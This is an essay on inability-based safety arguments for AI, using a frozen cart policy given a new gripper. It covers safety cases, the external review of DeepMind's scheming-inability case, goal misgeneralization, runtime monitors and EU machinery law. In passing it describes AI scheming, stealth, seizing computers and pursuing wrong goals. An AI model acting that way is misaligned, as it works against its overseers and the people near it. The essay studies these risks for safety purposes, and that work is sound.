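People who expect no trouble from giving a frozen policy a new actuator usually reason that the policy lacks the skill to do harm with it. This is an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it can't cause a given harm. AI companies have relied on such arguments for some of their most advanced models, and critics have examined that use in detail.

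### A Go program with an extra output

A popular version of the argument in online debates about AI risk concerns AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In training, a search through possible moves improves on the network's choices, and the network learns to imitate the improved choices. Defenders of the argument say that this process leads only toward perfect Go. They argue that the program cannot learn that people exist or that it runs on a computer, because the search covers only the rules of Go. More computing power would make it better at Go, but it would never try to seize the world's computers to play better, even if some sequence of moves could trick people into handing them over.

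On the same view, a program becomes dangerous once its model of the world includes itself and the people who might interfere with it. Searching a tree of moves for the best one is harmless, but if the problem also includes a person next door who wants to switch the computer off, stopping that person becomes part of finding the best move. Some defenders of this view concede that training might produce a goal of this kind without anyone intending it, and they can't say how likely that is.

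The argument carries over to the cart. Its network turns a camera image into driving commands, and adding a gripper doesn't enable it to scheme, meaning to secretly work toward a goal its makers don't share. But a system can do harm without scheming. If someone wired the Go program's "pass" output to a sprinkler valve, the program would flood the room by playing Go correctly. A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn, so the program would open the valve at the end of every game it played to the finish.

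Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, count the lack of a predictive model as a hazard, because a system that picks actions from reinforced patterns, without predicting their results, can't anticipate that an action will lead somewhere dangerous. A system may also model its surroundings well but its own body poorly, and hurt someone by moving a heavy arm whose effect it can't simulate. So without a model of its gripper, the cart can't plan to use it against a person, but it also can't foresee the harm and hold back when a hand is in the way.

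### Does each new kind of output need its own skill?

People also disagree about how hard it is for a system to master an output unlike those it already has, such as going from a robot arm to flying drones or trading stocks. One side starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that seeing and moving, which people find easy, are harder for computers than many tasks people find difficult. On this view, each new kind of output has its own high computational threshold, and the outputs a system starts with largely determine how much risk it poses.

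The other side replies that a system with long-term goals in the real world will very likely learn any ability that is useful to it, unless its design puts that ability out of reach. Someone whose life's goal depended on driving a forklift would learn to drive one, perhaps slowly and clumsily, or would build an autopilot for it.

The forklift argument applies only to systems that have such goals and can also learn. The frozen cart can't learn, so both sides could agree that it won't master its gripper. They disagree about more capable systems, where the evidence is mixed. An ordinary policy needed more than a million steps of retraining to use new puzzle tools well, which is consistent with a high threshold. But a vision-language model carried out handling tasks with a robot after receiving only a written explanation of the robot's commands. The threshold therefore depends on what the system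 learned earlier as well as on the output.

Both sides are talking about skilled use, but a policy can close a gripper without any skill, though using it well may take a great deal.

### The inability argument in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Several British industries use them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to advanced AI and illustrates the possible arguments with the example of keeping a diamond safe from a robber. In an inability argument, the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant. In a control argument, it is safe because the robber is in jail, and in a trustworthiness argument, because the robber would not steal it.

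The cart is less like the infant than it seems. If the engineers leave the gripper on a fixed command, the wiring keeps people safe, so this is a control argument. If they connect the gripper to an untrained output, the cart can close it. The claim that it won't do so at the wrong moment is about the cart's behavior, so it is a trustworthiness argument. Clymer and colleagues warn that such claims can fail on "black swans", inputs too rare to come up in evaluation but common enough to come up in use. The inability argument covers only deliberate, skilled acts, such as finding a box, gripping it and taking it somewhere.

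The standard test for inability is also stricter than watching a frozen system fail. A red team lists strategies the system could use to cause harm and designs safe stand-ins for them, called proxy tasks. The system has to fail these tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training meant to bring out hidden abilities. Its developers must also argue that it will stay incapable throughout its use, even as it learns or people modify it. The cart would probably not pass. Its inability lasts only while its policy is frozen, because its network could most likely learn to grip if it were given a gripper output and enough demonstrations.

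Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) developed a safety argument based on a system's inability to carry out cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They call inability the simplest and best understood argument for safety, but state that their template does not guarantee safety. They begin with the easiest routes to harm, reasoning that a system that can't manage the least sophisticated attack probably can't manage a harder one.

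This method is useful for actuators because the developer must work out how little skill the harm requires. A single stray command to a sprinkler valve is enough to cause harm, so the inability argument fails there, but even the easiest way to deliberately steal boxes takes a skill that the cart lacks. Goemans and colleagues also want developers to commit in advance to revising the argument when the context changes, and adding an actuator changes the context.

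The inability argument will probably stop working as AI becomes more capable. Clymer and colleagues rate it highly for how soon developers could use it and how much confidence it can give, but poorly for whether it will work for more powerful systems. An AI that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities the argument has to rule out. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability and later ones will need other arguments.

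### An inability argument under review

Google DeepMind published an inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that an AI with goals its developers didn't intend could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and the stealth of the most skilled humans. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities. Six outside reviewers spent about one day a week on the argument for three months (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*).

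The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm without stealth. One was Knight Capital's trading error. Another was the outage of July 19, 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In both cases the harm came from access to a privileged channel and the failure of ordinary controls.

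DeepMind could answer that its argument was about scheming, whereas these were mistakes, which it treats as a separate risk in other work. The reviewers found it unclear whether the safety case was meant to cover mistakes. Even so, the examples undercut the premise about stealth, because if an accidental change can get past ordinary controls and do enormous damage, a deliberate one may not need to be any stealthier. The reviewers also warn that unreliability alone, without a wrong goal, could cause severe harm.

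They asked whether the argument described only the language model or also its memory, tools and guardrails, which DeepMind hadn't specified. The same question matters for the cart. "It can't use a gripper" describes the network, but the system that might hurt someone is the network connected to a motor on a moving cart, in an aisle where people work.

Safety engineers generally treat safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators and surroundings, rather than of a single component. The reviewers point out that the aviation, nuclear power and medical device industries never rely on product testing alone. They also adopted the advice of Nancy Leveson, who analyzed the Therac-25 accidents, that a reviewer should try to show that a system is unsafe. Clymer and colleagues report her objection that safety arguments often omit important dangers and that the people who evaluate them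 may not notice.

### Harm from systems that don't work

Incompetence doesn't make a system safe, because broken products can hurt people. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) draws on a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, and covers 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology's failure had led to the reported harm. In Michigan, for example, software called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. Brian Russell, one of the people it flagged, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

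A case closer to the cart is the smoke and carbon monoxide detector that Nest Labs recalled in 2014. Owners could silence it with a wave of the hand, and the company recalled it because it found that other movements could also switch it off. As with the cart's gripper, an unintended command could reach a part of the device that mattered for safety.

Raji and colleagues sort these failures by cause. A new actuator on a frozen policy fits two of their categories: robustness issues, where conditions differ from those in development, and unanticipated interactions, where people use a system in ways its designers hadn't planned for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) also counts unfamiliar situations as a source of accidents. Holding a box in the cart's gripper puts the policy in an unfamiliar situation.

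The 283 cases can't show how often dysfunctional systems do harm, because the database collects incidents that journalists noticed. In many of them, the harm also came through officials who trusted a wrong result, whereas a gripper acts directly. But the cases do refute the general claim that a system has to work to be dangerous.

Raji and colleagues also criticize people who worry about AI that works too well, because that fear assumes AI works at all. They call concerns about losing control of AI extremely premature. AI has become far more capable since 2022, so that judgment is harder to defend now, but their evidence about broken systems doesn't depend on it.

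### Incoherent failure and pursuit of the wrong goal

Some researchers expect the failures of advanced AI to resemble such accidents more than they resemble scheming. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this. They gave language models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

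The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about subjects such as self-preservation. The models, all from 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Their errors became more incoherent as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Because hard questions also take longer, the researchers compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent.

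Model size had no consistent effect on how coherent the errors were. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were as incoherent as those of smaller models, or slightly more so. Another experiment used small networks trained to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

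Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They found that averaging many answers to one question reduces variance, but they note that this is impractical when actions can't be undone. For example, a cart that injures someone by closing its gripper on their hand can't undo the injury by trying again.

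*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects to the conclusion because the measure ignores how large the error is. A model with a tiny variance and an even smaller bias counts as almost completely incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. One of the "Hot Mess" researchers replied that "coherence" had been a confusing name for consistency between attempts, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

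The cart shows why consistency is a poor guide to whether a system has a goal. Suppose closing the gripper in a clear aisle is always a mistake, and each closing counts as an error of 1. If the cart closes it with probability p, the average squared error is p. The squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is 1 − p.

| Cart with an untrained "close gripper" output | Chance of closing at each step | Error-incoherence |
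|---|---|---|
| Samples, driving logits well above the new one | 0.24% | 99.8% |
| Samples, driving logits well below the new one | 98% | 2% |
| Greedy, driving logits well below the new one | 100% | 0% |

Hägele and colleagues compare a value of 0 to classic misalignment, but none of these carts has a goal involving its gripper. The carts differ only in the level of their logits and in how the software picks a command.

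In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. In a capability generalization failure, by contrast, the agent no longer does anything sensible.

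When a cart accidentally drags a box, its behavior is partly competent and partly arbitrary. Because it still drives well, it can drag the box a long way and do more damage. It may also reach its shelf and collect the full reward, since its training never penalized dragging boxes.

The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that making an agent more competent can reduce capability failures while making its pursuit of a wrong goal worse. If engineers train the cart to use its gripper but still reward it only for reaching shelves, it should squeeze fewer things by accident, but it might also learn to move other people's boxes out of its way.

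### Testing the premises

The argument that the cart is safe because its policy can't use an actuator depends on four assumptions: the policy stays frozen and doesn't adapt, causing the harm takes skill, the default output is harmless, and nobody rewires or retrains the system.

The cart satisfies the premise that the policy can't adapt because it has no memory, though a frozen policy with memory might adapt. The premise is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the inability to learn that keeps the cart from becoming skilled enough to steal boxes also keeps it from learning to stop grabbing them by accident.

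The premise that harm needs skill is false for opening a valve. It is also false, less obviously, for dragging a box, because the cart's driving skill provides all but one of the commands. Being unable to use an actuator prevents harm only where the missing skill is most of what the harm requires. A developer has to check this for each actuator and each kind of damage, because general facts about the policy aren't enough to determine it.

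Whether the default output is harmless depends mostly on people's choices, such as which valve position they assign to an output of zero. A safety argument has to cover the actuator's presence as well as its commands, since even an idle actuator can spoil the skill the policy learned without it.

The premise that the cart won't be rewired is the easiest to break. Connecting the gripper already rewired it, so a safety argument made before then no longer applies. Retraining the policy might take only days. Such an argument is even harder to maintain for frontier models because, as reviewers of DeepMind's argument observe, developers are actively working to add many of the abilities that would invalidate it.

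*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a worked example. A fictional robotics company wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The difficulties listed for the claim that the company could take the agent down in time include growth in the agent's abilities while the claim is supposed to hold, and code already in shipped products, which would stay in the robots after the agent was taken down.

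A policy's inability to use an actuator is a sound argument for safety only when the policy has no memory, misusing the actuator would take a long series of untrained commands, someone has tested the default on the real machine, and the owner reassesses the risk after every change.

### Would the failures show up in testing?

Defenders of the inability argument can still reply that incompetent failures are limited and easy to spot. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that competently pursues a wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad situations, whereas an incompetent one only risks accidents. On detection, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) argues that developers are unlikely to deploy systems that have both wrong goals and failing abilities.

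The reply about limits holds as a comparison. A cart closing its gripper at random won't search for the worst thing it could do or hide what it has done. But the harm from an accident has no fixed limit. MIDAS had no goal of bankrupting anyone, yet it made tens of thousands of false accusations because the state had given it that many cases.

Detection depends on how often the failure happens. It is visible in the first second if a greedy cart closes its gripper at every step, and within a few minutes if a sampling cart does so with a probability of 0.24% per step. Owners may deploy a failing system anyway. Raji and colleagues cite a facial recognition pilot at New York's transit authority that went ahead despite a reported error rate of 100%. But warehouse staff who see their cart grab at the air will probably disconnect the gripper.

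Rarer commands are much harder to catch. If the cart makes N decisions without closing its gripper, the tester can be 95% confident only that the probability of closing it on any one decision is below about 3/N, because a higher probability would leave less than a 5% chance of seeing no closings. An hour at ten decisions a second gives N = 36,000 and a limit of one in 12,000. A cart at that limit would close its gripper about 24 times in an eight-hour shift.

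To be equally confident that the expected number of closings in actual use is below one, testers need three shifts without a closing for every shift of use. For 100 carts that each work 250 shifts a year, that is 75,000 test shifts, or 750 per cart, to cover one year. So if the policy samples such commands only rarely, its incompetence does not show up early, at least to testers who only watch.

Reading the probability of a gripper command directly from the softmax is better than waiting for the policy to sample it, because it reveals even a one-in-a-million chance. However, it covers only the situations engineers feed to the network. Greedy execution removes rare random draws, but the policy will still issue the gripper command in rare situations where that command has the highest score.

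### What "safe" covers

In the Go argument, "safe" means that the program won't work against people on purpose. The cart is safe in that sense with a gripper and would be just as safe with a sprinkler valve or a circular saw, because this sense of the word doesn't cover what the actuator might do.

In a safety case for advanced AI, "safe" usually means unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as the billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths that Clymer and colleagues give as examples. DeepMind had not defined a threshold for severe harm, so the reviewers of its argument set their own at losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. A warehouse cart counts as safe by that standard almost whatever its gripper does, because a crushed hand is far below the threshold.

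Raji and colleagues argue that a product that hurts people because it doesn't work has failed at something more basic than alignment with human values. A cart that grabs things at random is defective, even though it intends no harm. Safety engineers apply the word "safe" to the cart, gripper, warehouse and staff together, so no test of the network alone could justify calling the system safe.

Barrett and colleagues offer a way to choose between these meanings. They want decision-makers to list the simplifications they rely on and show that each is true enough for the decision at hand. "The cart can't use its gripper" is true enough for deciding whether the cart might plan a theft, but not for deciding whether someone may reach into a shelf while the cart is parked beside it.

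## What should be checked before a frozen policy is given a new actuator?

The engineers can make the gripper much safer without changing the network's weights, because most of the useful measures apply to the wiring, the surrounding software or the gripper itself. The order of these measures matters because the later ones work badly without the earlier ones.

### Choose the resting command

Before connecting any output, the engineers should decide what the gripper does when it receives no command, both in normal driving and in a power cut. The European Union's machinery safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires that a machine not start unexpectedly or drop what it holds, even when the power fails or comes back. A gripper that needs current to stay closed would drop its box in a power cut, so the cart needs one that keeps its position without power. Such a gripper would also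 stay closed on a trapped hand, so it needs a manual release.

A good default does not stop the gripper's weight and position from affecting the driving.

### Find out what training did to the output

If the network has a spare output, the engineers need its training history, which they can get from the training code or whoever ran it. The cart's policy has no spare output, so they only need to check the output they add.

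They can then fit the gripper, record camera images with it open, closed and holding a box, and compare the gripper's logit with the driving logits for each image. This would show, at least for the recorded situations, whether a cart is going to close its gripper on 98% of steps.

### Block the command by rule

A low logit makes the command rare but still possible, so the engineers should use a mask to force its probability to zero. However, *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the usual mask, which sets the logit to a large negative number, makes the probability only virtually zero.

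The size of the masking number therefore matters. Suppose the driving logits are 6, 2, 1 and 0, the gripper's logit is 0, and a programmer masks it by adding −10. The gripper command still has a probability of about one in nine million. One cart would close its gripper about once in 32 shifts, and 100 carts working 250 shifts a year would do so nearly 800 times. Adding a number such as −100 million makes the probability so small that the computer rounds it to exactly zero. Replacing the logit, as Huang and Ontañón do, is also safer than adding to it. If an unusual image raised the gripper's logit to 12, adding −10 would leave it at 2, whereas replacement would give the same masked logit whatever the network computed.

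The mask has to act before the policy chooses an action. If the software only discarded gripper commands afterward, the gripper would stay still, but a cart that chose "close gripper" on 98% of steps would waste those steps. Masking before the choice restores the old driving probabilities exactly. A second block after the choice, in separate software, is still useful in case the mask fails. If the policy instead sends each motor its own number, there is no probability to mask, so the software should discard the new actuator's number and send the default.

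Blocking the output is right for the cart because its policy network has no information about when gripping helps. A separate program can operate the gripper, closing it only when the cart has stopped at the right shelf and a sensor detects a box and no hand. A learned predictor of when closing the gripper is valid would need examples of useful closings, and phasing in the new action would need further training, so neither helps a cart whose policy is frozen.

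Anyone with access to the software can remove the mask. The machinery regulation requires machines to record changes to their software and its configuration, so the removal should at least be logged.

### Limit what a command can do

The regulation also sets an order for safety measures. The maker should remove a hazard by design if possible, then add protection against what remains, and only then warn users. For the cart, that favors buying a weak gripper over limiting a strong one in software.

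Further limits can cover time, speed and frequency. A cart whose unblocked gripper opens and closes at random could drag a box more than 60 meters at a time. If the wheels had to stop after two seconds with the gripper closed, the cart would drag the box about 3 meters plus its braking distance. The limit should stop the wheels rather than open the gripper, which might drop a load. If the cart could travel at only 0.3 meters per second with the gripper closed, it would carry 9 joules of kinetic energy instead of the 225 it has at full speed. Allowing one closing per order would cap closings at 200 a shift, compared with about 690 commands without a cap. It would also reduce wear, which limits on force alone did not prevent in Raffin and colleagues' robot neck.

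Software actuators need limits on quantity or money. A cap of 100 trades per order, enforced by a separate program, would have limited Knight Capital's old function to 21,200 trades instead of over 4 million.

An actuator can still cause harm while staying within its limits, for example by lightly squeezing someone's fingers or gently gripping the wrong box. The limits also have to be enforced by hardware that keeps working when the policy's computer fails.

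### Keep a simpler controller in reserve

Runtime assurance means checking a controller while it operates and overriding it when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the field, describes a common form called the Simplex architecture. An unverified complex controller, such as a neural network, runs the machine while a monitor checks for approaching safety violations. If the monitor detects one, a switch hands control to a backup controller.

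The backup can be much less capable than the network. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), it needs only a simple, verified way to keep the machine safe or make it safe again. For the cart, a program that brakes and holds the gripper still may be enough.

But if engineers verified that program before adding the gripper, they have to verify it again. Suppose the cart weighs 200 kilograms, travels at 1.5 meters per second and brakes with a force of 200 newtons. It stops in 1.13 meters. If the gripper is holding a 50-kilogram bin on wheels, the cart needs 1.41 meters to stop with the same braking force. A monitor set for the empty cart would start braking 28 centimeters too late.

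Some designs don't need a backup verified in advance. In one approach, software keeps simulating what the backup would do from the current position, so the machine can always fall back on the latest plan that ended safely. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace advance verification. In one of its case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. For the cart, such checks would be only as good as the simulation, which would have to include the bin.

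Switching is also too slow to prevent the gripper's first squeeze. The 2026 paper describes an alternative, a shield, which can keep the gripper from closing while a hand is in the way, if a sensor can detect the hand.

In the traditional Simplex design, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) presents a version that can hand control back and retrain the network during operation. A frozen policy can regain control this way, but it can't be retrained. If the policy has no memory and regains control in the same spot with the same camera image, it will produce the same command probabilities that led to the problem. The backup should therefore move the cart or wait for a person before handing back control.

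The monitor should track the cart's position and speed as well as its commands, because a network that has reverted to a constant output may issue commands that look ordinary while the cart drifts into a shelf.

### Repeat the old tests

The last check is to repeat the driving tests with the gripper powered and working as it will in service. The engineers should use the same routes in four set-ups: without the gripper, with it attached and open, with it closed and empty, and with it holding the heaviest box allowed. Comparing the first two shows how the gripper's weight and position affect the driving.

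A short test can miss a real loss of skill. Suppose the cart's completion rate falls from 99% of trips to 97%, which triples the failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, the engineers need about 760 trips in each set-up. At 200 orders per shift, testing all four set-ups would take one cart about 15 shifts.

Good test results apply only to the routes and loads tested. If the policy has a memory, they also apply only to runs of the length tested.

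### When a gripper makes a new machine

In the European Union, whether the gripper legally turns the cart into a new product depends mainly on the machinery regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Its term is "substantial modification". A change counts if it meets all of these conditions:

- Someone makes it, by physical or digital means, after the machine is on the market or in service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
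- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The hazard or risk requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

A change can therefore be substantial even if the software stays the same. Adding a gripper that can crush a hand creates a new hazard, and the change is substantial if the remedy is a sensor that has to stop the wheels through the existing safety controls. The change might not be substantial if the gripper is too weak to injure anyone, or if it needs only a fixed guard with no connection to the controls and the cart stays stable. The words "digital means" also cover removing a mask to activate a gripper that was already there. Repeating the driving tests also helps answer the legal question, because a cart that hits more things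 with the gripper attached poses a greater risk.

Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties, so the warehouse would have to reassess the cart and declare that it meets the law. Under the preamble to the European Union regulation, the modifier doesn't have to repeat tests on machines in a larger assembly if the change doesn't affect them. The gripper alters both the cart's body and its camera image, which weakens any argument that this exemption covers the driving because no weight in the network changed.

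If the cart's maker planned for a gripper from the start, adding it is not a substantial modification. The maker's risk assessment should then have covered it, including foreseen software updates and how the parts affect one another.

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with controls a machine relies on to be safe. It requires an analysis of how a proposed change to equipment or code affects safety before anyone makes the change. It also requires a return to the earliest stage of the safety work that the change affects. The machinery regulation requires that the stop controls of machines built to work together also stop related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. A stop button designed for the wheels should therefore stop the gripper as well.

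### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system already in use that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The definition already applies, but the main duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

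Most of those duties no longer apply to the cart. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, leaves AI in machinery almost entirely to the machinery regulation. The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The 2026 regulation did not change the machinery regulation's definition of a substantial modification or its start date.

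Other frozen policies will fall under the AI Act, and for them adding a software tool can matter as much as adding a gripper does for the cart. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank's analysis, lists adding external tools among the changes that may affect compliance. If the change is substantial, the law treats the result as a new system, and whoever made the change becomes its provider and is responsible for a new assessment. When CERRE published its analysis in June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes count as substantial.

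The 2026 amendment specifies that the original provider must supply technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one. That could give the new provider information about masks and training that the weights don't show. Article 18 of the machinery regulation makes the modifier responsible but contains no such duty for the original provider, so a warehouse may need a contract to get the cart's training history.

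CERRE also gives a hospital example in which updating one system can cause trouble in another. The first system estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and the second uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. An update to the first may not count as substantial if it is covered by a plan its maker declared in advance. But the second could then receive scores outside the range its maker tested, and its alarms could get worse even though nobody had changed it. A gripper can affect the cart's driving network in the same way by changing the network's camera image.

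### Planned changes to medical devices

The United States has a formal version of such a plan for medical devices. Since a change in the law at the end of 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to authorize a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them, and changes that follow it need no new submission.

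A plan that covers retraining an algorithm would not cover a new actuator. If the manufacturer of an insulin controller connected the same frozen policy to a second pump for a different hormone, it would have to assess that change. It would generally need a new regulatory submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and adding a second hormone almost certainly would.
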